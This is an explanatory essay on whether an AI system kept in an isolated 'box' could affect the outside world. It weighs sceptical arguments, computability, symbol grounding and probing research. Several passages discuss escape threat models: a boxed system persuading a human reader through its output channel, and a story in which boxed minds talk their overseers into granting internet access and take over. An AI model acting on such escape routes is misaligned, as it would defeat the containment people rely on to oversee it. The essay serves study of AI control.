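# Outside-Context Problems and the Limits of a Boxed AI System

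## What is the claim that code in a box can only solve problems within its context?

Some people doubt that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe because a program runs on a computer, takes in data that people have selected and formatted, and returns an output. They conclude that it can solve only the problems that exist within this arrangement. To do great harm, it would have to find money and allies, get past security measures and keep running while people tried to stop it, and they argue that those problems lie outside the arrangement.

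Engineers usually isolate a computer to keep a program away from things it might damage, and they assume that a more capable program needs stronger isolation. The doubters claim that an isolated program would be unable to use a way out even if it had one, however good it became at its work inside. If they are right, much of the worry about advanced AI would have an easy answer, because developers could keep the system on its own machine and pay little attention to its goals.

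The everyday version of the claim is that AI is only electrical signals in some wires, with no hands, feet or wheels, and that people run the power plants. *Thoughts on AI "escaping the box"* (2024) describes this as a common argument and replies that human intelligence is only electrical signals in some meat, which came without gills or wings, presumably meaning that people dive and fly anyway. The exchange settles little, because humans, unlike the AI, started with hands. More careful versions of the argument borrow an idea from a novel, knowingly or not.

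### Banks's outside-context problem

The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks introduced the term "outside-context problem" in his science-fiction novel *Excession* (1996). It means a problem that people can't anticipate because they lack the necessary concepts or experience. His example is a tribe on a large, fertile island that has tamed the land, invented writing or the wheel, subdued or befriended its neighbours, and has labour to spare for building temples. Then an iron ship without sails comes into the bay, trailing steam. Men carrying odd-looking sticks come ashore and tell the islanders that they now belong to an emperor, who expects tax. Banks writes that most civilisations meet such a problem just once, much as "a sentence encountered a full stop". One of his inspirations was the computer game *Civilization*, in which a battleship can arrive while the player is still building wooden sailing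 ships.

Whether something is an outside-context problem depends on who is facing it. The steamship is one for the islanders but not for its crew. Even very intelligent beings can face such problems. Most of the characters who face the one in *Excession* are Minds, artificial intelligences far more capable than any human. They encounter a black sphere that seems to be older than the universe and resists every attempt to probe it. When the sphere sends out a wave of destructive energy, one of the Minds transmits a complete copy of itself into the sphere in desperation, and the attack stops. So Banks's term covers problems that nobody foresaw, including some that the victim can still solve. The sceptical argument about AI needs a stronger claim, that there are problems the system cannot solve even after they arrive.

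(Writers on AI also use the phrase the other way round, with AI as the steamship and humanity as the islanders.)

### Boxes, language models, tools and agents

In this debate, a box is an isolated computer on which people run an AI system while restricting what can pass in and out. A typical box has a text-only channel and no internet connection. It resembles the sandbox used in computer security, where an analyst runs an untrusted program with a little storage of its own and little or no network access. The operators want answers to narrow technical questions without giving the system a chance to take control of anything. Boxing makes a system less useful, but the loss is smaller for one that only answers questions than for one that is supposed to act.

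The most exact way to describe a box is to list its channels: what data go in, what signals come out, and who or what receives them. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that a box with no output is safe but useless, and *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the companion site to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point. A useful box therefore needs at least one output channel.

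Most of the systems now at issue contain a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a vast set of adjustable numbers. On its own, a language model is somewhat boxed in. According to the blog post *Where AIs Fail*, such models mostly take in text, perhaps with some images, and produce text or other media. They go beyond this mainly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting a model to other software.

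A tool is a program or device outside the model that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a laboratory machine. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is an AI system that works this way over many steps to pursue a task, choosing each action after reading the result of the last. A boxed system can still use tools whose effects stay inside the box, such as a code interpreter on the same isolated machine. A web browser would break the isolation because it connects the system to the internet.

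Training is an input channel that is easy to overlook. Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of text about the outside world before anyone puts it in a box, and closing the channels afterwards does not remove what the model learned from that text. A sealed language model therefore has information about the outside world that a program with only its own data lacks.

The word "context" already has a technical meaning in AI. *Context Windows*, a guide from the software company Snowflake, defines a context window as the maximum amount of text, measured in units called tokens, that a model can work with during one request. Instructions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool results must all fit in that space, and the window itself stores nothing after the request ends. Engineers can enlarge a context window, but the sceptics are referring to a limit that more memory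 would not remove.

### What the sceptics have argued

In his 2017 blog essay *Outside the box*, Piekniewski proposes that intelligence is what protects animals against "unknown unknowns", while the AI of the time could deal only with "known unknowns". Known unknowns, in his sense, are kinds of variation that a system's designer knows about and either writes into the program as assumptions or covers with similar cases in a dataset, and whatever the designer did not foresee is outside the box.

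Piekniewski's evidence is how machine-learning research is usually done. A team tunes a model on a well-known dataset and reports a percentage improvement, all of which happens inside the box. The researchers' choice of model happens outside it, as does the gradual contamination that occurs when a whole field repeatedly tests its ideas on the same data. The best models then fail on new data. Piekniewski recalls that researchers in the 1990s considered the recognition of written letters solved until the arrival of CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep automated visitors out.

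This argument is good when applied to datasets but weak when applied to sealed computers, because Piekniewski's box consists of data and assumptions. A system with full internet access could still be in it. He also offers no lasting reassurance. He compares "real AI" to a genie that will not want to go back into its bottle, and he expects people to build it this century, perhaps in the first half.

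A 2021 essay in the newsletter Desystemize makes a more searching version of the claim as it works through a paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The essay starts with Go, the board game at which the program AlphaGo beat the best human players. Go has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, but any one of them is easy to describe because the board has a fixed size and each intersection is empty, white or black. A friend's mood has no such preset list of possible states. The friend may be excited about tonight's concert, worried about being out of shape, and distracted by a parent's operation, and the person describing the mood has to make up suitable states like these on the spot.

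From this, the essayist concludes that deciding which details of the world to turn into data is part of intelligence. When a system learns from a dataset it didn't help make, someone else has already made those decisions, and the system can be only as smart as the chosen states are useful. To do better, it would have to choose its own states, act on them, see what went wrong and start recording something it had been ignoring. That requires real experiments, which are limited by how fast events happen in the world, not by how fast the processor runs. The essayist therefore sees no need to fear a computer takeover.

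The argument's last step is too quick. The essay targets the "intelligence explosion", in which a system rewrites itself over a weekend and rules the world by Monday, and the essayist concedes that superintelligent AI remains possible. Showing that a takeover could not happen that fast does not show that it could never happen. One reader similarly replied that air travel speeds up the spread of viruses, and that a limit on the speed of that spread does not make it harmless.

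The complaint about ready-made states is much older than current AI. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, lectured on it in 1971 and returned to it in a 1986 postscript. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he says the first symptom is that a small addition to the idea of a program often forces a complete rewrite, beginning with the data structures. Roitblat (2025) updates the complaint in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calling the problem "anthropogenic debt". He argues that people solve most of the problem before the model begins by supplying the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, which leaves the model only simple computation.

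The computer scientist Peter Denning goes further than Roitblat, whose point is about who does the encoding. Computers process only what someone can encode, and Denning thinks much human knowledge is hard or impossible for anyone to encode, according to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia valódi veszélye* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully without being able to explain how. The Cyc project set out in the 1980s to write down common sense and produced a database of 25 million entries in 40 years, but in Denning's view expert systems still could not use background knowledge as people do.

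### Intelligence and its situation

A second argument concerns minds in general. In a widely shared essay, *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that human intelligence is a very specific kind that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and that no general-purpose kind exists for machines to have. Squirrels, for example, remember the locations of several thousand acorns, which no human can do. Kelly argues that because engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, a mind built for everything will do worse at each task than a mind specialised for it. He also coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Against this belief, he argues that problems such as cancer need experiments as well as thought, and that an AI must be embodied in the world to be useful.

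Kelly's conclusion is milder than his title. He grants that AI will speed up discovery considerably, that he could be wrong, and that a superhuman AI is a remote possibility worth some attention. His case has failed to persuade some computer scientists. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog, cites it as an example of an unconvincing argument and calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours. His denial that intelligence has a single scale has fared better. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the scale, but it argues that a capable system may fail at something obvious and still have outstanding general intelligence, and that brilliant performance on one kind of test is not good evidence of broad ability.

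François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for deep learning, made the broadest version of this claim in a 2017 essay against the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In MIRI's account, Chollet argues that a mind is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive a week. Improving the brain alone therefore gains little, and the surroundings limit what any individual mind can do, however good it is. Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

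The reply to the theorem is worth following in detail, because it bears on every claim that a system works "only in its context". Take a sequence of coin flips. If every possible sequence is equally likely, then heads and tails are equally likely after any history whatever, and no method of prediction can do better than half right. That is the theorem in miniature. But nobody lives in such a world. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, gives the probability of heads after M heads and N tails as

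(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives tails a chance of 1/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about 2/3. The rule doesn't assume a particular coin, so it learns a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time about as readily as one that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. With a fair coin, it soon settles close to one half and predicts almost as well as if it had known the coin was fair. It does miss patterns that a person spots at once, such as strict alternation. So some methods work in far more situations than others, provided the world has some regularity, and a method can depend on its situation only very loosely. MIRI's example is that humans can function on the Moon and an octopus cannot.

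MIRI also argues that needing some experience of a new situation does not mean a system needs a lot of it, or that gathering it takes decades rather than days. MIRI adds that anyone who claims minds can never outgrow their surroundings has to explain how humans came to do so much more than chimpanzees, who also have bodies and an environment.

These replies seem to me fairly damaging to arguments about embodiment, but they don't answer the *Desystemize* objection. Laplace's rule applies to a world that someone has already divided into heads and tails. AlphaGo Zero, the main example used in reply, is a successor of AlphaGo that taught itself Go to a superhuman level in three days. It was given a board whose intersections each have three possible states. Both examples show how much a system can do once the possible states are defined, but neither system had to find those states itself.

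Chollet's later paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) still ties intelligence to a "scope of application", but treats it as a matter of degree, defined by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he even said that humans do have general intelligence. He explained that evolution could have written the right behaviour directly into our genes if our environment had been fixed and predictable, but it was neither.

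*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) gives the clearest academic statement of the situational view. It defines intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully and ascribes it to an "agent-in-context", since an agent's performance generally changes when its surroundings do. Both defenders and critics of boxing can cite this definition. Critics can point out that, under it, a model that gains a search engine or a patient human reader becomes part of a different system with different abilities.

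### The argument in numbered steps

None of these sources gives the whole argument about boxes. The version below combines the parts they give, and it does not depend on how clever the system is.

1. A boxed system meets problems only in the terms that the box supplies.
2. It cannot solve a problem if those terms leave out something essential to solving it.
3. To affect the world at large, it would have to solve at least one such problem.
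4. Therefore a boxed system cannot affect the world at large.

In *Missing Context*, Briggs and Briggs give a thought experiment that fits the first premise. They ask the reader to imagine being the AI, shut in a box and sent to another universe with its own physics. *Desystemize* and Roitblat argue for something like premises 1 and 2. Kelly's remarks on cancer research support premise 3.

The argument is logically valid. Let C be the set of problems within the box's context, S the set the system can solve, and R the set it would have to solve to have a large effect. The first two premises imply that every problem in S is also in C. The third implies that at least one problem in R is outside C. The system cannot solve that problem, so it cannot have a large effect.

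Premise 3 is stronger than it seems, though. There may be many ways to affect the world, each with its own R, and for the argument to work, every R must contain a problem outside C. Showing that a system cannot design a new weapon by pure thought rules out only that one way. The conclusion also covers only effects that the system has to work out for itself. The *Desystemize* essay ends with a different danger, that people are handing decisions to algorithms much stupider than themselves, and a program that someone has put in charge can do damage without any insight.

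### Four meanings of "context"

The proof works only if C is the same set throughout, but "context" has at least four meanings in this debate. The example of a chess program running on a computer in a club room shows how they differ. The electricity company plans to cut power to the street at noon on Friday, and a club member wants the program to prevent the outage.

The chess program cannot deal with a power cut because it cannot represent one. Its data structures hold only the 64 squares, the pieces, the side to move and a few facts about castling and the clock. More computing power would improve its chess, but a programmer would have to build new data structures for it to represent a power cut, as McCarthy complained.

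Suppose that the club replaces it with a language model. The training text is full of fuses, generators and electricity companies, so the system can at least process a question about a power cut. It now lacks information, because nobody has entered the date, the street, or the computer's location on that street. Such cases are common and undramatic. *Where AIs Fail* mentions that Google's Gemini cannot tell whether it is running on an iPhone or in a developer's workbench, and so gives instructions that work only in the web app. The model can represent both possibilities but has no data to choose between them.

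The member then types in the company's notice, the address and the wiring plan. If the cut is for routine maintenance, the training text probably contains plenty of similar cases. If the supply is instead about to fail in a way that no engineer has ever described, the system has the vocabulary and the facts but no earlier case to go by. This sense of "outside context", novelty, is the closest to Banks's and to Piekniewski's "unknown unknowns". The computer engineer Robert J. Marks describes this gap when he tells Mind Matters (2020) that computers can only interpolate the data they have and cannot think outside the box. In *Future of AI*, from his textbook Deep Learning with Python, Chollet makes the same claim about language models, which he describes as collections of small memorised text-processing programs, helpless with anything that has no direct equivalent in the training data. Both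 claims are about what systems can do, so tests can refute them, and a conclusion about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Finally, suppose the system finds the remedy, which is for someone to plug the computer into the generator in the yard before noon. If it can output only chess moves, it has no way to communicate this, so the obstacle is a lack of influence. Displaying the remedy on a screen would remove that obstacle, because the club member could read it and plug the computer in.

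Each gap needs its own remedy, and a system may have one without the others. For example, a system given new data structures may still not know the date of the power cut, and one that knows the date may still be unable to move the plug. I suspect much of the argument's appeal comes from sliding between these meanings. A typical version starts from the premise that a program only manipulates the symbols people give it, which is true of every program and concerns representation. It adds that stopping a power cut means doing something outside the computer, which is also true but concerns influence. It then concludes that no program can stop a power cut. This doesn't follow because, in the notation above, S lies inside one set and R extends outside a different one. The language model with a screen and a willing reader is a counterexample.

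Which premise is weaker depends on which meaning of "context" is held fixed. If it means representation, premise 2 is close to a truism, but premise 3 is doubtful because ordinary text has words for money, governments and power stations. A sceptic must then argue, as Denning does, that the words are not enough. If it means information, premise 2 holds for any fact that the system neither has nor can work out, and the dispute is over how many such facts a large effect would require. If it means novelty, premise 2 is doubtful, since people sometimes solve unfamiliar problems using familiar concepts. If it means influence, premise 2 is true by definition, because a system cannot bring about what its output cannot bring about. The argument then depends on which channels the system's output can reach, and if one of them leads to a person, the system can influence whatever that person can be talked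 into doing.

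## Can a program represent problems about the world outside its computer?

A chess program can't represent a power cut, but this is a limit of the program. The same computer could run a simulation of the local electricity grid, and a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 explains why.

### What a universal machine can take in

Turing imagined a machine with a long tape of symbols and a processor with a finite number of internal states. At each step the processor reads one symbol and looks up that symbol and its current state in a table. The table specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter, and whether to then move left, move right or halt. The table is finite, so anyone can write it out as a string of symbols.

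Turing showed that one machine, the universal machine U, can take the table of any other machine as part of its input. If c(P) is the string describing machine P, and d is some data, then

U(c(P) d) = P(d).

U follows the copied table line by line and produces the same output P would have. If P never halts on that data, neither does U. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, except that its memory and running time are limited.

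So a new program can give the club's computer any data structure that any computer could have. If a problem has a finite description, someone can write it down in a finite alphabet and the computer can store it. The members could encode the power cut as a sentence, a wiring diagram or a table of streets and times. Encoding the problem doesn't make it any easier to solve. A program that only stores the sentence can do little except print it back, and a person or a training process still has to find a program that does more.

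### Counting the problems

Some problems have no finite description. To see why, consider an alphabet of s symbols, which gives s strings of length one, s² strings of length two, and so on. We can number all the finite strings by starting with the shortest and using alphabetical order within each length. Every finite description in English, mathematics or machine code then has a number, so the set of finite descriptions is what mathematicians call countable.

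Now consider yes-or-no problems over the natural numbers. Each one assigns a yes or a no to every number, as "Is n prime?" does. Suppose someone claims to have a complete numbered list of these, beginning like this:

| Problem | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is n a square? | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| 2. Is n prime? | no | **yes** | yes | no |
| 3. Is n even? | no | yes | **no** | yes |
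| 4. Is n greater than 2? | no | no | yes | **yes** |

Reversing each answer on the diagonal gives no, no, yes, no, and so on. The result is also a yes-or-no problem, but it differs from problem 1 on the number 1, from problem 2 on the number 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. The same argument shows that any other list is incomplete. In the usual notation, there are ℵ₀ finite descriptions but 2^ℵ₀ problems, which is a larger infinity. Nearly all yes-or-no problems therefore have no finite description, and no program can express them.

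This result does not support the sceptics, because the proof does not depend on the box. An engineer writing a specification and a mathematician at a blackboard also use finite strings from a finite alphabet, so they cannot represent these problems either. Nobody can give an example of such a problem, because the example would be a finite description. But sceptics can state in a sentence the problems they think a boxed system would face, such as getting money, finding allies and staying switched on.

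Someone like Denning could answer that a sentence about finding allies leaves out most of what people know about how to find them. That may be true, but it is an objection to the quality of the description, which counting descriptions doesn't help settle.

### Casares's machine and Turing's thesis

A finite description of a problem does not guarantee that a machine can recognise a solution. Casares (2014), in *Problem Theory*, defines a problem as a range of candidates x together with a condition P(x) that is true of the solutions and false of everything else, and a resolution as a process that searches for the solutions. He calls a problem expressible only if a mechanical procedure can determine P(x) in finite time for every candidate, which is a stricter requirement than having a finite description.

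The standard example of a problem with a resolution but no calculable condition is finding all the programs that eventually halt. A machine can list them by running the first program for one step, the first two for two steps, the first three for three steps, and so on, printing each program when it halts. This eventually prints every halting program. But if a program hasn't appeared after a million years, it may run forever or it may just be slow, and Turing proved that no procedure can determine which for every program.

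Casares takes the general result from a 1944 theorem by the logician Emil Post. He concludes that a machine able to execute any resolution still cannot express some problems. It also cannot resolve some problems, and others have no solution.

To apply his results to every possible problem-solver, Casares must assume Turing's thesis, which states that a Turing machine can compute whatever any purely mechanical process can calculate. He follows Post in treating the thesis as a law of nature rather than a theorem. If people had some "intuition" that reached answers no machine could compute, his results would cover only computable problems, and a sceptic could claim that humans can solve problems that programs can't.

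Casares doubts that such an intuition exists. He counts people as universal computers too, given enough time and memory, since Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating. A sceptic would have to show both that Casares is wrong and that a boxed system would need the intuition to cause harm. Raising money or getting past a security guard does not seem to require deciding whether arbitrary programs halt.

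### Symbols that may not refer to anything

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the string "power cut" inside a computer isn't about power cuts. The member who types the words means something by them, but the computer only has a pattern of voltages and rules for turning it into other patterns. Philosophers call the relation between a word and the thing it stands for "reference", and on this view the computer's symbols don't refer to anything.

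In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) starts from systems that manipulate tokens by explicit rules based only on their shapes. People can interpret the tokens, but the interpretation is in their heads, as with the words in a book. Harnad builds on the Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, answers Chinese questions by following rules about the shapes of the characters.

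Harnad gives the example of a foreigner trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown words. Cryptologists manage something similar with ancient languages, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. Learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone seems impossible to Harnad, and he compares a purely symbolic program to someone attempting it. The symbol grounding problem is how the program's symbols could get meaning from anything except more symbols.

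He thought a system could solve the problem by starting with analog copies of what reaches its sensors. Learned filters would then pick out the features that distinguish a horse from anything easily confused with one, and the system would attach the word "horse" to the filter. Once "horse" and "stripes" were grounded in this way, the system could learn "zebra" from a description. He did not think attaching a camera to a finished symbol system would be enough, because most of the difficulty is in telling horses from mules, donkeys and everything else.

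Harnad suggested using neural networks for the filters, so he did not oppose them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that he aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle's also covers neural networks. A language model is a neural network, so Harnad's argument needs an extra premise to apply to it, usually that text is itself only symbols. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded.

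The closest thing in philosophy to a boxed AI is probably the brain in a vat from Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The brain has always lived in the vat, and a computer feeds its nerves signals that give it the experience of an ordinary world. Putnam argues that the brain's word "tree" does not refer to trees, because nothing in the history of its language ever had contact with one. At most, the word refers to trees in the illusion, or to whatever in the computer produces them. For the same reason, its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats, so the brain can't truly think that it is in a vat.

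Putnam's conclusion depends on the signals having no causal history that connects them to trees. He therefore supposes that the machinery came about by chance, so the signals don't trace back to a programmer who had seen trees. A language model differs because people who had seen trees wrote its training text.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen base a reply on this point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their reply with the example of the mathematician Peano. People today can refer to Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which his name has a history of use. A model that learns from that community's writing may gain the ability to refer to things in much the same way.

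*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) notes that their reply draws on semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam helped found this view, so anyone who uses his brain-in-a-vat argument against language models has to explain why the training text does not count as contact with the world.

### The octopus on the cable

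Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, and those intents concern something outside language. The model can't learn this relation because it gets only the expressions.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders.

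The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and she accepts that. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give her a useful answer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it her question.

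The octopus has two weaknesses. It could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, a gap shared by any system that has only ever received text. Its failure with the bear looks more like a lack of information. The octopus has read only two people's messages about their daily lives, while a modern language model has read survival guides and accounts of bear attacks, and a current chatbot will give sensible advice to someone facing a bear.

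Bender and Koller could fairly answer that their argument covers only systems trained just to predict strings, and that developers now also train chatbots on human judgements. They could also argue that the advice means nothing until the islander reads it. But they predicted that a system without meaning would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they gave the bear attack as an example of such a test.

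In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the idea that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there is no such thing. The meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps anyone has seen. A country could issue stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and a model can learn many of these relations from text. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, much as a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O lacks part of the concept of water.

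Piantadosi and Hill also respond to the suspicion that text carries too little information to reveal much about the world. Physicists have shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single changing quantity. Text may be a similarly limited record of human thought. They also cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It received no data on zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

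They treat reference as one optional part of a concept, and they don't claim that language models have human concepts in full. Specialists remain divided. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Probing for an inner map

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell what a system means from its architecture or training data, and that researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. A common way to examine internal states is to train a probe. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher records the activations for many inputs, trains a much smaller model to predict some fact about the world from them alone, and tests it on inputs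 not used in training. If it does well, the activations contain the fact. A linear probe can only form weighted sums, so it can do little to work out the answer itself.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover rough latitudes and longitudes for places, and dates for historical figures, from Llama 2, a family of language models trained only on text. But the location of a place is fixed, so a model might do well by storing associations between names. Board games are a stricter test because the correct answer changes with every move.

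In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line, so the disc on a square can change color many times. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to produce legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a story about overhearing a game to illustrate the question of whether such a model represents the board. If an eavesdropper keeps calling out legal moves, and you then find a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the board, the eavesdropper probably used the grid to keep track of the game.

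Li's team looked for such a grid in the activations. Their more flexible, nonlinear probes identified a square's state with 88% to 98% accuracy, but linear probes reached only 76% to 79%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes work well if the categories are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Li's team also altered the activations so that the probe read a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. This is evidence that the model uses the board information, which probing alone can't show because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

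Later work has mostly strengthened the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports on seven language models trained on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Without labelled examples, the researchers matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They also found that the different models had learned very similar features.

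*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests a more awkward possibility, that much of a probe's score comes from facts anyone could get without following the game. Its most demanding baseline uses only whether someone has played on a square, who did so and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The probe gets credit only for what it adds:

share of headroom recovered = (probe's accuracy − baseline) / (best possible accuracy − baseline).

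With the "mine" and "theirs" categories, the linear probe reaches an accuracy of 0.99 and recovers 92 per cent of the headroom, so the activations do track the flips. In the same analysis, the evidence for a world model is strongest with these relative categories, which qualifies the original claim about black and white.

Othello-GPT also gives a partial answer to the *Desystemize* objection that somebody else always has to choose the states. Its designers gave it names for the moves but no information about what a square could contain. It developed the states of the squares by itself, dividing them in a way the first researchers hadn't tried. But Othello is a tiny, rigid world in which the list of moves completely determines the board. Modeling it well doesn't guarantee that a system can model a city's electricity supply well, and an experiment on planetary orbits illustrates that a system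 can even predict well from a wrong model.

### Are some things too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that there is no adequate model of the most important things in the world. The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* step by step before replying to it. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain is a complex system, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive workings in software, and that no mathematical model can predict such a system. They conclude that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and superhuman machine intelligence even more so.

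They define a complex system partly as one whose behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, so that averaging over its history loses information. They say statistical training on past data must fall short for such systems, because the past is not a fair sample of what comes next. They apply this not only to the brain but also to the world an AI would have to act in, which makes the argument relevant to boxed AI systems. If they are right, no program could adequately model markets, governments or conversations.

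Rapaport's main reply is that their evidence doesn't support the kind of impossibility they assert. They say the obstacle can be known a priori, as with the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts, but they offer no such proof. Their evidence is that existing mathematics can't overcome the obstacle, plus the opinions of eminent physicists that no revolution in mathematics will change this. Before Newton, people could have argued in a similar way that mathematics would never solve the problems that calculus later solved.

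Rapaport also denies that a useful model has to be perfect. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads. The pilot of a hot-air balloon does better with a few facts about hot gas than with the position of every atom. People drive cars and hold conversations with very incomplete knowledge, so it isn't clear why a machine would need more. The book also claims that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a neural network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport answers that ChatGPT arguably responds that way, although he doesn't think it understands what it produces.

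Landgrebe and Smith also give one argument against approximations, which is that the results will "deviate exponentially from reality". Small errors grow, so a slight mistake about today's weather can ruin a forecast for next month, no matter how fast the computer is. Rapaport seems to misread this as a point about how long the calculation would take. Forecasters cope by predicting a few days ahead and then starting again from new measurements, and people deal with markets and with each other in roughly the same way. A sealed system would lose track of a changing world because it can't take new measurements, not because it can't represent the world at all.

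### Reference or a usable model?

Suppose Putnam's argument applies to the language model in the club room, so its word "generator" refers to nothing. The member who reads its message still knows which machine in the yard to use, so the computer stays on. Bender and Koller are right that the reader gives the message its meaning, but that doesn't make the message less effective.

A faulty model could make the system's advice fail even if its words referred correctly to things in the world. For example, its model of generators might leave out fuel. Casares makes the related point that pocket calculators are useful even though they attach no meaning to the numbers they divide.

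If a robot arm replaced the club member, no person would connect the words to the things they refer to. The system would need something like Harnad's filters to identify a plug in a camera image. An engineer can test for that by counting how often the arm finds the right plug. An arm that always found it would keep the computer powered, though this would not persuade Searle that the system understands plugs.

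So a sceptic who claims that a system can't represent a problem has to name a distinction that the problem depends on and the system's model lacks. That is easy with the chess program. For a language model, the sceptic would have to find the missing distinction case by case, and further training might then supply it.

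## How much can a system infer about the world from the data it holds?

The language model in the club room can represent a power cut, but at first it doesn't know when this one will happen. If someone had saved the electricity company's maintenance schedule and the club's address on the same machine, the model could combine them to work out the date. So whether a boxed system has enough information for some larger task depends on what it can infer as well as what people have given it.

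### Half a megabyte from the stars

The best-known case for the power of inference is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim in a pattern, one star each second. The pattern stops after about a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than a typical phone photograph.

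Statisticians notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the next one, and that the message starts roughly repeating itself at the 16,385th bit. They conclude that it is a grid, 512 groups wide and 256 rows high. After years of scrutiny, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other as a pattern of cells that update by a fixed rule. The researchers show bright students only the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224, to avoid fooling themselves. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional space. The researchers make a major revision after the third grid and learn little from the fourth, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted.

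In the story, humanity is the program in the box, living in a universe simulated by aliens who think slowly and not very well. People work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and take over before the aliens notice. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple drop on a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

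However, the humans used more than the grids to escape. From the grids alone, they inferred some physics and made some guesses about who was sending them. Before the escape, the aliens also explained how to signal back and spent a long time trying to teach humanity the word "rock", and the humans then read the aliens' physics papers. The author also chose a message that intelligent people could decode, so the story illustrates a possibility but isn't evidence for it.

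### What a bit of evidence can do

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a system can infer from its data, but he argues that it is much higher than people assume. One more bit of data, he writes, can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Repeated data adds nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it.

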